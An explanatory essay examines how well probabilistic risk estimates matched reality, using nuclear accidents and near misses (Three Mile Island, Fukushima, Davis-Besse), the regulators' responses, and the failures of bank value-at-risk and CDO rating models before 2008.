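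In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which it conceded in a later account had presented very low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". In the policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the NRC said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. It also told its staff not to make the study's probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision, though they could still use them to compare designs or requirements. The NRC supported wider use of PRA within such limits, and it later wrote rules for changing reactor requirements based on risk.

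Ten weeks after the policy statement, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Coolant drained away, operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and human errors among the important contributors to risk, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore useful, even though its estimate of the total risk was doubtful.

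### Counting the accidents

A predicted rate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies 0.75 core melts in the world's 15,000 reactor-years of operation. Three accidents melted a large part of a reactor's fuel in that time: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is four times the prediction, but if the predicted rate was right, there was still about a 4% chance of three or more such accidents. Other ways of counting the same history produce very different results.

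| What counts | Observed frequency | Chance of at least this many if 1 in 20,000 was right |
|---|---|---|
| One melt in 4,300 American reactor-years | 1 in 4,300 | 19% |
| Three accidents worldwide | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| Five reactors, with three at Fukushima | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Eight reactors, on Raju's list | 1 in 1,900 | 0.0001% |

The percentages assume that melts are independent. The three at Fukushima had the same cause, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence against the estimate. Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors, and their estimate looks reasonable against the American record, although a single accident is a weak test. Their stated range also fits the worldwide record better than their central figure does. If the true frequency was 1 in 4,000, at the top of that range, the chance of five or more melted reactors worldwide was 32%.

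Raju reaches eight by adding two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and one at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. However, Raju is disputing the much lower figures claimed for newer designs. The French company Areva put the core damage frequency of its EPR at about 1 in 1.4 million, and Westinghouse gave about 1 in 2 million for its AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear operator gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

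The test assumes that accidents happen at random with a constant frequency λ. It treats all values of λ as equally likely at first, then updates on *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years. When λ*T* is small, the probability that the true frequency is no higher than a claimed λ is roughly (λ*T*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*n* + 1)!. For the EPR, λ*T* is about 0.011, so with eight accidents the probability is about 5 in 10²⁴. With three accidents, it is still less than 1 in a billion. If the old accidents are evidence about the new design, the EPR's figure is therefore not credible, regardless of the dispute over how to count them.

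That proviso is doubtful. No EPR or AP1000 was in operation when Raju wrote, and Areva had not claimed that reactors of the 1970s were as safe as its new one. Raju tries to answer this objection by assuming that the accident frequency falls exponentially as the industry gains experience, which raises the EPR figure's chance of being right only to about 3 in 10¹⁶. But the calculation caps the total improvement at a factor of 50, and this cap largely determines the result. A frequency that ends at 1 in 1.4 million after at most a fifty-fold fall must have started at 1 in 28,000 or lower, which would have made eight accidents extraordinarily unlikely. Raju's test shows that figures near 1 in a million cannot have been true of the world's reactors on average, but not that a new design misses its target. Areva has no operating record to support its figure either, so the claim depends entirely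 on the design analysis.

Raju also asks whether reactor suppliers believe their own risk figures. They were reluctant to sell to India because its law let the plant operator recover some accident costs from them. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 10 million per year, insuring the full capped liability of about 25 billion rupees should cost roughly 2,500 rupees a year. Even if an accident caused $200 billion in damage, a high estimate for Fukushima, the expected cost would be only $20,000 a year. The suppliers' reluctance suggests that they expected more risk than the PRAs showed, although a company may also refuse a remote chance of bankruptcy almost regardless of how much it is paid to accept it.

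Defenders of PRA reply that an assessment describes one plant in its present state, and that old, foreign or experimental reactors don't test it. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, accept part of this reply. They count five core damage accidents, excluding experimental reactors as well as Saint-Laurent and Greifswald, where the damage involved less than 1% of the core. The objection to counting experimental reactors doesn't apply to Raju, who had already left them out, but it affects some higher counts. In an article reprinted in The Asia-Pacific Journal's *Nuclear Energy and Risk* (2012), the physicist M. V. Ramana cites an accident frequency that may be as high as 1 in 1,400, depending on the definition of core damage.

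The reply is weaker when it excludes every foreign plant, because most existing reactors belong to the same generation, come from a few vendors and face similar dangers. In *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake*, a review of what Fukushima meant for PRA, Siu, Compton and colleagues (2016) warn analysts against dismissing events at plants of other designs or in other countries. An analyst who dismisses them will almost never see an accident that counts against an estimate, because a single plant seldom runs for more than a few decades.

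### Near misses as a larger sample

Near misses are far more common than meltdowns, so they provide more data for estimating how often core damage occurs. A near miss, or precursor, is an event that would have damaged the core if something else had also gone wrong. Analysts estimate the probability that each precursor would have ended in core damage, add these probabilities and divide the sum by the number of reactor-years. For example, a fleet might have twenty precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 200 chance of core damage. The probabilities add up to 0.1, so the estimated core damage frequency is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

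The NRC published its first study of this kind in 1982. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, NRC analysts screened 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, identified 169 precursors and judged 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. For the same period, the NRC estimated a core damage frequency of 2.3 in 1,000, about 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure.

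Part of that gap comes from giving Three Mile Island a probability of 1. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, consider this an overcount, because the stuck valve might have closed. But even without Three Mile Island, their figures for American reactors imply about 1 in 1,000 before 1980, which is 20 times the study's estimate and four times the top of its stated range. These figures are stronger evidence of optimism than the meltdowns are, because they draw on dozens of events.

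In the same data, American precursors from 1980 onwards give a core damage frequency of about 1 in 17,000, close to what the plants' own PRAs reported. Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom worked at a Swiss nuclear plant, attribute the lower frequency to the modifications and training that followed Three Mile Island. This evidence suggests that PRA was far too optimistic about the American plants of the 1970s but roughly right about their successors.

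The agreement is less independent than it looks, because the analysts usually use a PRA to estimate the probability that a near miss would have become an accident. If the PRA omits a way for the event to get worse, the precursor estimate will be too low as well. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the American precursors between 2000 and 2010. They also caution that their method may miss rare events beyond those a plant was designed to withstand, and Fukushima was such an event.

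Near misses in Japan, South Korea and India, excluding those of 2011, imply a core damage frequency of about 1 in 7,000 for the three countries together. The underlying probabilities are crude because the analysts derived them from scores on an international severity scale, but the result is about 140 times the frequency that Fukushima's operator had calculated for its own reactors.

### What the operator knew about tsunamis

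Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) estimated the core damage frequency of its Fukushima reactors at about 1 in a million per reactor-year at full power. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) reports that TEPCO's probabilistic risk assessments covered only accidents that begin inside the plant. TEPCO's analysts considered a complete loss of power, but they assessed each reactor separately and assumed that a neighbouring reactor could supply electricity.

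On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a tsunami of about 15 metres then flooded the site, disabling all but one of the 13 backup diesel generators. The surviving generator, at Unit 6, also supplied Unit 5. Units 1, 2 and 3 had no neighbouring unit that could supply them with power, and their cores melted.

The plant's tsunami protection was based on a fixed scenario. When TEPCO got permission to build in the 1960s, it used the highest wave on record at a nearby port, about 3.1 metres, from the Chilean earthquake of 1960. At the utilities' request, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers later developed a standard deterministic method, which it published in 2002. The method required engineers to take the large historical earthquakes in each zone of the sea floor, vary their position and shape, and design for the highest resulting wave. At Fukushima Daiichi this gave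 5.7 metres. The method made little allowance for a great earthquake in a zone with no record of one, such as the sea floor off Fukushima.

In July 2002, a few months after the society published its method, the Japanese government's earthquake research body reached a different view. It judged that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, and put the chance of one somewhere along the trench in the next thirty years at about 20%.

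TEPCO engineers presented a probabilistic tsunami study at a conference in 2006, using a site in Fukushima as their example. They assigned frequencies to many possible earthquakes, rather than choosing one worst case, and calculated how often waves would exceed each height. Reuters reported after the accident that, on the most pessimistic assumptions, the study gave about a 10% chance in fifty years of a tsunami that would test or overrun the plant's defences. That is roughly 1 in 475 per year. TEPCO treated the work as research into a method still under development and did not change the design height. The civil engineers' society first issued its own probabilistic method in 2009, and only as a draft.

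A wave above 5.7 metres would not necessarily have melted a core, since the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above sea level. But even if only one such wave in a hundred did so, tsunamis would add about 2 in 100,000 per year to the core damage frequency, some 20 times the total in TEPCO's PRAs. The tsunami estimate by TEPCO's own engineers therefore made the company's PRA total hard to believe, but nobody combined the two figures.

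TEPCO's staff made another calculation in 2008, during an earthquake safety review ordered by the regulator. They modelled the source of a destructive 1896 tsunami as if it lay off Fukushima, which the government's forecast allowed, and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site. Executives doubted that the forecast was reliable. In July 2008 they decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question and to keep the existing design height in the meantime. TEPCO reported the calculation to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

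In 2012, Japan's parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and that neither had made sure the plant could withstand one. The government's own inquiry also faulted TEPCO's preparations and recommended risk analysis that included external events. In 2015, the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that the country's nuclear plants were too safe for such an accident to happen.

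Acting on the 2008 calculation might not have prevented the meltdowns. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that a seawall built for the calculated wave would not have stopped the real one, which was larger and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge argued that watertight doors and rooms could have protected the power supply.

### Which method failed?

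TEPCO's PRA did not cover the tsunami, so it may still have been right about the accidents it did cover. Broken pipes and failed pumps might damage a core only once in a million reactor-years. TEPCO made a very large omission error by treating that figure as the reactor's whole core damage frequency. Siu and Compton's group acknowledge that PRA analysts had generally discounted external floods before 2011, even though floods had struck nuclear plants in France in 1999 and in India in 2004.

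TEPCO could have included earthquakes and fires in its risk estimate. Ramana cites a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission core damage estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for Peach Bottom, an American plant with the same type of containment as Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO's estimate was 1 in a million, and much of the difference is probably due to the earthquakes and fires it left out. The National Research Council found that the Japanese regulator had no specialist PRA staff and had left such assessments to the operators' discretion since 2003.

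The fixed rule also failed, and more directly, because TEPCO built to the design height of 5.7 metres, while the 1-in-a-million estimate had very little effect on what it built. Nobody at TEPCO had used a PRA to argue for weaker tsunami protection. Officials and industry representatives told the National Research Council that Japan preferred deterministic approaches over PRA, so its policy was fairly close to what people who distrust risk estimates would recommend. Its fixed requirement was too weak, and the 2006 probabilistic study was one of the few pieces of work that identified this before the accident.

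The 2008 calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami was deterministic, so crediting PRA alone with the warning would be too generous. The calculation differed from the official method only in assuming an earthquake where none had been recorded. The choice of scenario mattered more here than the choice of method. Either method could have exposed the danger once someone accepted that such an earthquake was possible, and TEPCO put off acting on both results.

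Fukushima therefore supports the half of the one-way rule that lets a risk estimate add requirements. It even suggests a stronger version, in which an estimate above the tolerance obliges the operator to act by a fixed date, since TEPCO was free to add protection and chose further study. The case has much less bearing on whether estimates should be allowed to remove requirements, though it does show how badly that could have gone. If a regulator had accepted 1 in a million as the total risk, almost any safeguard at the plant would have looked unnecessary, even after multiplying the figure by ten to be safe.

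Outcomes at nearby plants depended heavily on details that a total risk estimate leaves out. At Fukushima Daini, about ten kilometres down the coast, the tsunami also caused major flooding, but one of four external power lines survived and the operators avoided core damage. At Onagawa, farther north, the wave stayed below the level of the site but got past a barrier and caused significant flooding. After 2011, the NRC had American plants inspected for flood protection and found that floods well below the design height could add significant risk if seals failed or water took a path that nobody had analysed.

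### Japanese estimates since the accident

Under a system introduced in December 2013, Japan now requires operators to carry out a PRA every five years and publish the results. The PRAs for the pressurised-water reactors that have restarted cover internal failures as well as earthquakes and tsunamis, the hazards whose routine omission mattered most in 2011.

The new estimates are still remarkably low. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, compared eleven Japanese pressurised-water reactors with American ones of the same generation. They looked only at accidents that begin inside the plant and, where they could, removed internal flooding from the American figures to match the Japanese ones. The estimated core damage frequencies averaged about 1 in 400,000 for the Japanese reactors and 1 in 42,000 for the American ones. Some Japanese plants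 that had been running for decades had estimated frequencies as low as those claimed for new American designs.

Differences between the plants explain part of the gap. An earlier assessment found that the backup facilities Japanese operators have added since 2011 roughly halve the core damage frequency, which leaves most of a tenfold gap unexplained. The age of the assessments does not explain it. Japanese analysts assume lower failure rates for several important components, including emergency generators and pumps, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Narukawa and colleagues could not calculate each factor's contribution, but they conclude that the low figures reflect modelling choices and data as well as equipment, and that readers should not treat them as direct measures of safety.

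American estimates have tended to fall since the 1990s, but recent estimates for many Japanese reactors are higher than those of 2004, even though operators have added equipment. This suggests that the earlier Japanese estimates were too optimistic. Narukawa and colleagues cite George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, who described a "10⁻⁶ culture" in Japan, an expectation that PRAs would produce estimates of about 1 in a million. They warn that if a PRA understates the risk, an operator can use the low estimate to justify leaving the plant as it is.

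A tenfold difference between countries is large enough to decide a request to relax a requirement. With a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, the average Japanese reactor in the comparison would pass and the average American one would fail, even though the reactors are broadly similar. Accident records will not show which set of estimates is closer to the truth, because even if the eleven Japanese reactors were only as safe as the American average, internal failures would damage a core among them about once in 3,900 years.

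## Davis-Besse: a reactor inspection postponed on a risk estimate

In late 2001 the NRC let the owner of Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, postpone a safety inspection by about seven weeks, partly because NRC staff had estimated that the added risk was small. The inspection revealed that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. Unlike TEPCO, which had failed to act on its estimates, the NRC used one to loosen a safety demand. It had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so it used its guidance on licence changes.

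### The NRC's conditions for a relaxation

Under a policy it adopted in 1995, the NRC uses PRA both to support new requirements and to remove unnecessary ones, so the policy is not a one-way rule. Regulatory Guide 1.174 contains the procedure. The NRC's 1998 edition was in force in 2001, and the current edition is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). An owner who wants to change the terms of a plant's licence estimates how much the change would increase the core damage frequency, and the NRC compares the estimate with these limits.

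| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits are ten times stricter for accidents that would release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby could take shelter or leave. The NRC treats all of these limits as approximate.

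The owner must meet four conditions in addition to showing a low risk estimate. The plant must still comply with the regulations, unless the owner is openly asking for an exemption. It must keep successive layers of protection (defence in depth), so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. It must keep adequate safety margins, which in practice means meeting engineering codes with some room for error in the analysis. Finally, the owner must monitor the effects of the change closely enough to notice deterioration long before it endangers the public.

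These conditions are largely a response to omission errors. The NRC concedes that it is difficult, "if not impossible", to determine how much a PRA leaves out, and it values defence in depth partly as protection against unforeseen failures. The NRC could have allowed larger increases in risk while still adequately protecting the public, but it chose not to because estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

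### How the inspection came to be delayed

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review for Congress, traces the decision to the spring of 2001. Inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found large cracks in several nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel and hold the control-rod machinery. The cracks ran around the nozzles instead of along them, so a nozzle could snap and shoot out under pressure, leaving a hole through which cooling water would escape.

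In August the NRC asked the owners of the twelve reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting the reactor down. The owners of ten reactors agreed to the date. The NRC let an eleventh, D.C. Cook 2, wait until mid-January because it had already been shut down for about a month that autumn. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, asked to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

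In mid-September, NRC staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five conditions, compliance with the regulations, and they later doubted that one too. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage from the vessel and its connected parts, so the plant was probably already in breach, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. But according to GAO, the NRC wanted direct proof of a leak before it would enforce that rule, and getting proof required shutting down the reactor for an inspection.

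The staff instead drafted an order to shut down by 31 December because the plant might be in a hazardous condition. At the end of November, with the order before the NRC's commissioners, officials asked FirstEnergy whether it could offer anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day the company proposed to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor 7 degrees Fahrenheit cooler and assign a dedicated operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. Within days the NRC accepted the offer and dropped the order. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing". Staff gave weight to the dedicated operator, but the NRC learned after the decision that this person would also have other duties.

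The staff's estimate was the product of two numbers. They put the frequency of a nozzle breaking off at 1 in 50 per year, and they took from FirstEnergy a probability of about 1 in 370 that such a break would lead to core damage. Multiplied together, these gave an added core damage frequency of 5.4 in 100,000 per year, or about 1 in 18,500. For the seven extra weeks the NRC reported an added probability of about 5 in a million. (Seven fifty-seconds of the annual figure is closer to 7 in a million, but nothing in the dispute that followed turned on the difference.)

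FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002. On 27 February, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*, the company reported cracks in three nozzles. When workers began to repair one of them, it came loose. They cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid, and in early March they found a cavity the size of a pineapple beside the nozzle. The acid, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a crack and corroded all six inches of the lid's carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained. The lining had held, though it was not designed to withstand the pressure, but it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

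### What the estimate left out

GAO reports that the number of cracked nozzles and the extent of the cracking were consistent with the staff's predictions. But the staff had not modelled corrosion of the lid.

The NRC later calculated how close the plant had come to core damage, as part of a near-miss programme it had set up in 1979 after the Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study. The resulting *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) covers the year before the shutdown and includes two other defects found during repairs. After a large leak, a reactor's emergency pumps must draw spilled water from a basin called the sump and recirculate it. At Davis-Besse, loose debris and unsuitable paint could have blocked the sump, and debris in the water would probably have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

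| What the later analysis included | Added probability of core damage in one year | Ratio to the staff's annual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nozzle breaking off | 5 in 100,000 | about 1 |
| The same, plus the cavity in the lid | 6 in 10,000 | about 11 |
| The same, plus the sump and pump defects | 6 in 1,000 | about 110 |

Over equal periods, the error was a factor of about 110. The final figure of 6 in 1,000 is 1,200 times the 5 in a million on which the NRC says it relied, but the first covers a whole year and the second covers seven weeks. The error came from omitting the corroded lid and the blocked sump, each of which accounted for roughly a factor of ten. These factors multiply because a corroded lid makes a leak more likely and a blocked sump makes a leak more dangerous.

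Most of the risk came from one sequence of events. The analysts put the chance of the cavity bursting into a large leak at about 3 in 100 for the year, the chance of the sump then failing at 1 in 5, and the chance of operators being unable to recover at 4 in 5. Multiplied together, these give about 5 in 1,000. The NRC had put the chance of sump failure at 1 in 20,000 in its standard models.

The later figure is also an estimate, and it depends on expert judgement about how fast the cavity grew. Under other plausible assumptions, the analysts got results from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100, which would put the staff's error between 40-fold and 550-fold. But for nozzle failure alone, the later analysis gave almost the same result as the original. The NRC had since halved the frequency of a nozzle breaking off, but its newer model gave about twice the chance of core damage afterwards, so the two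 corrections cancelled out. An uncertainty analysis of only the staff's two inputs would therefore have missed nearly all of the error.

People disagree about whether anyone should have foreseen the corrosion. The NRC called it "unforeseen" in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Its staff believed that leaking coolant would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals, as it had at the six sister plants. But a 1987 industry study had found that concentrated boric acid could corrode up to four inches of steel a year, and the NRC had recognised in a 1994 internal memo that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid. It set the problem aside because the damage would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength. FirstEnergy later concluded that the nozzle at Davis-Besse had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

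### GAO's criticism and the NRC's reply

GAO hired three professors of nuclear engineering to examine the estimate. They criticised the NRC staff for ignoring corrosion and cracks that ran along the nozzles, and for not analysing the estimate's uncertainty. They thought a proper analysis would have shown so much uncertainty that the estimate was of questionable value. GAO also found that the NRC had barely documented its decision and had no guidance on how to weigh a risk estimate against the other conditions. GAO did not conclude that the decision was wrong, given what the NRC knew at the time and that no accident followed.

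The sharpest disagreement was over whether the estimate had met the NRC's limits. GAO found that the annual rate of 5.4 in 100,000 was more than five times the limit of 1 in 100,000. The NRC (2004) replied that the annual rate was only an intermediate step. It said that because the plant would run for just seven more weeks, the increase averaged over a year was 5 in a million, which was acceptable.

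Averaging over a year can make almost any brief danger look acceptable, though the NRC was right that seven weeks of a danger are less harmful than a year of it. A reactor with a core damage frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year could run for three days and add only 8 in a million to the year's probability of core damage. The NRC has a separate guide for short periods when safety equipment is out of service, with a limit of 5 in 10 million. The Davis-Besse estimate was ten times that limit. The NRC answered that the limit did not apply, because it was meant to stop plants from running at more than 1 in 1,000 per year for longer than about five hours. According to the later precursor analysis, Davis-Besse had averaged about six times that frequency for a year.

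Even by the NRC's own calculation, the estimate was half the limit. If the NRC had multiplied the estimate by a margin factor to allow for omission errors before comparing it with the limit, any factor above two would have ruled out the delay, so the factor did not need to be close to 110.

The NRC said that it had also considered three of the other four conditions. In an evaluation it wrote a year after the decision, it reasoned that the plant complied with the regulations because FirstEnergy's inspections had followed the engineering code. It also reasoned that defence in depth remained because all three barriers against a release of radioactivity, including the reactor vessel, were "intact and reliable". It judged the margins adequate because even the largest cracks found elsewhere had left the nozzles strong. The evaluation did not address monitoring, which the NRC told GAO in 2004 was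 "not relevant" to a decision that lasted only six weeks. The judgements on defence in depth and margins relied on the same belief about the lid as the risk estimate, so they gave no independent protection against an unforeseen failure.

That belief came partly from FirstEnergy. The NRC said that any risk assessment assumes complete and accurate information from the plant's owner, and that its staff had understood that the lid had been cleaned. An NRC task force later found FirstEnergy's statements inconsistent with other evidence. The NRC was relying heavily on this assumption in a case where it was especially weak, because an owner asking for a delay has an obvious reason to describe the plant favourably.

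It is also unclear how much the estimate influenced the decision. Some officials told GAO that they had accepted the February date largely because of it, while another had ignored it. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found no records that settled the question.

### How much harm did the delay do?

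The NRC pointed out that an inspection on 31 December would have found the same corrosion. The danger had been growing for years, and the delay prolonged it by seven weeks. At the average rate in the precursor analysis, the chance of core damage during those weeks was about 1 in 1,200, or somewhat more if the cavity was still growing. That is a serious risk to take for a more convenient shutdown date, but it is a small part of the total risk from the corrosion.

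Fixed requirements had allowed the rest of the damage. Inspectors did not have to remove the insulation that hid parts of the lid, and the NRC permitted up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak beside the cavity was about one-fortieth of that limit.

The inspection, which was meant to look for cracks, also found a hole. The staff had estimated the risk of leaving known cracks unexamined for seven more weeks, but they could not estimate the chance that the inspection would uncover a different problem. At Davis-Besse, uncovering one turned out to be most of the inspection's value. This is a reason to be more careful about relaxing inspections than about relaxing most other requirements.

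### The other relaxations

NRC officials told GAO that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year as they did for Davis-Besse, though that total isn't a count of relaxations based on risk estimates. Under companion guides to Regulatory Guide 1.174, plant owners can use PRA to justify testing pumps and valves less often, inspecting fewer pipe welds or keeping equipment out of service longer for repairs.

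Such changes save money, but they can also improve safety. Fewer inspections can reduce workers' radiation dose, and allowing more time for repairs can let a plant avoid a shutdown, which carries its own risks. *$600M Damage to Ohio Nuclear Reactor*, a news story reposted by Resilience, lists two events of the 1990s that the NRC rated about as dangerous as the damage at Davis-Besse. In 1994, coolant was accidentally drained during a maintenance shutdown at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas, and in 1996 the Catawba plant in South Carolina lost outside power. Both events happened before the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174.

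The overall safety record since then is reassuring but weak as evidence. American reactors have run for more than 2,500 reactor-years since 1998 without a core damage accident. If the true core damage frequency were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of such a record would be 88%. If relaxations had made the frequency ten times higher, the chance would still be 29%. The record therefore makes a disastrous effect unlikely, but it can't show that the permitted increases in risk were as small as the owners calculated.

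Evidence about individual relaxations can be much stronger when the parts involved fail fairly often. Suppose owners test 10,000 valves a year and normally find ten that don't work. If they start testing less often and the number rises to thirty, they will know within a year or two that the risk estimate was wrong, probably before a valve fails when a reactor needs it. The NRC's monitoring condition is meant to catch such errors, so that these relaxations can be tried and reversed. The Davis-Besse decision offered no such feedback, because it concerned a single lid that nobody would examine until the delay was over.

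GAO studied only that decision and did not compare relaxed requirements with unrelaxed ones across the industry, so its findings can't show how often relaxing requirements on the basis of risk estimates goes wrong. The NRC has continued to expand the practice. In July 2026 it proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules that would make more use of risk estimates from design to decommissioning (NRC, 2026). According to Power Magazine, the package would create alternatives to prescriptive requirements and revise the controls on changes to a plant's licence terms.

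## Bank risk models before 2008, and the limits regulators then set on them

Loans default far more often than reactors damage their fuel, so a few years of records are enough to check many of a bank's risk estimates. Banking is also a clear case of estimates being used to loosen requirements, because regulators let banks use their own estimates to reduce the capital they must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks usually want to hold less of it because the same profit then earns shareholders a higher return. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international capital standards, and each country writes them into its own rules.

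### Value-at-risk and the backtest

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of trading days, often 1%. If a bank's daily VaR at that level is $23 million, it can expect to lose more than that on two or three days a year. A common way to calculate VaR is to take the past 500 trading days, work out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each, and find the loss that only the five worst days exceed.

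Under rules that the Basel Committee adopted in 1996, a bank could base its capital for trading losses on its own VaR model, but it had to multiply the result by at least three. Supervisors then backtested the model by counting exceptions, which are days when the loss is larger than VaR. If a bank had more than four exceptions in 250 trading days, its multiplier rose in steps, reaching four at ten exceptions. The multiplier was a margin factor that depended on the bank's record.

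This was a much stronger test than anyone could apply to a reactor. A correct model has an 11% chance of producing more than four exceptions in 250 days, but about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ten or more.

In the third quarter of 2007, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than its 99% value-at-risk estimate on 16 days, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. These were its first such losses, known as exceptions, since 1998. A quarter has about 64 trading days, so a correct model would average fewer than one exception. If exceptions were independent, the chance of 16 under a correct model would be below 1 in 10¹⁷. Credit Suisse had seven exceptions in the same quarter. Bear Stearns had ten, compared with about three expected at the 95% level it used.

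UBS's model was also wrong before 2007, but in those years it overstated risk. A correct model should have produced about 20 exceptions over the roughly 2,000 trading days from 1999 to 2006. UBS had none, which a correct model would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of producing. A supervisor who took this clean record as proof that the model was cautious would have been badly wrong about 2007, when its VaR was far too low.

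Value-at-risk (VaR) models failed in 2007 largely because they relied on data from calm markets. Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10 million. Its 99% VaR, the loss it should exceed on only one day in 100, is then about $23 million. If the standard deviation rises to $35 million, the bank will lose more than $23 million on about one day in four, or 16 trading days in a quarter. UBS's losses exceeded its VaR that often in one quarter of 2007.

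The model also adjusts slowly. After 50 turbulent days, a 500-day window still consists mostly of calm ones. Its five worst days are probably all turbulent, so VaR has risen to the loss that the bank exceeds on one turbulent day in ten, still ten times as often as intended. The Basel rules required only one year of data. A longer window is more likely to include an old crisis, but it responds even more slowly to a new one.

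Backtesting detected the problem within a quarter, but the consequences were small. Even ten exceptions raised a bank's capital requirement by only a third, and the test treated a loss just above VaR the same as a ruinous one. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a risk.net article, puts UBS's write-downs on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) at $18.7 billion for 2007 and $19 billion for the first quarter of 2008. To cover both with a multiplier of four, UBS would have needed a VaR of more than $9 billion, far more than any bank reported at the time. UBS blamed overconfidence and poor risk management.

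Regulators have since turned to expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days. Two portfolios can have the same VaR of $23 million even if one loses an average of $30 million on its worst days and the other loses $3 billion. Expected shortfall distinguishes them. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would make this change for American banks. The new measure still depends on data, or a scenario, that includes the very bad days.

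### How the safest mortgage securities defaulted

To make a mortgage security, a bank pools many mortgages and sells ranked claims on the payments, called slices. Losses fall on the lowest slice first and reach the top slice only after those below it are worthless. Rating agencies such as S&P estimate how likely each slice is to default and give their highest rating, AAA, to those they consider safest. Banks also bought middle slices from many pools, combined them and divided the result into new slices, creating a type of collateralised debt obligation (CDO). Griffin and Tang note in their study of CDO ratings that most of the CDO notes banks issued before mid-2007 had AAA ratings.

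These ratings depended heavily on the assumed correlation between defaults, or how strongly they tend to occur together. In an invented example, a pool contains ten loans, each with a 10% chance of default. The middle slice fails if three or more loans default, and the top slice fails if five or more do. A CDO combines the middle slices of ten such pools, and its top slice fails if five or more of those middle slices fail.

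The loans may be independent, or they may be linked through house prices. In the linked version, there is a 1 in 10 chance of a housing crash. Each loan has a 55% chance of default in a crash and a 5% chance otherwise, so its overall chance of default is still 10%.

| Chance of failure | Independent loans | Linked loans |
|---|---|---|
| Top slice of one pool | 1 in 610 | 1 in 14 |
| Top slice of the CDO | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 10 |

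An analyst who has the right default rate for every loan can therefore underestimate the risk of the CDO's top slice by a factor of about 300. Combining the middle slices makes the new top slice safer than the old one if the loans are independent, but more dangerous if they are linked, because a crash then ruins nearly all the middle slices at once. Backup generators that share contaminated fuel create the same problem in a reactor PRA. Rating agencies had little data on how often defaults happen together, because defaults are rare in good times and American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide for decades.

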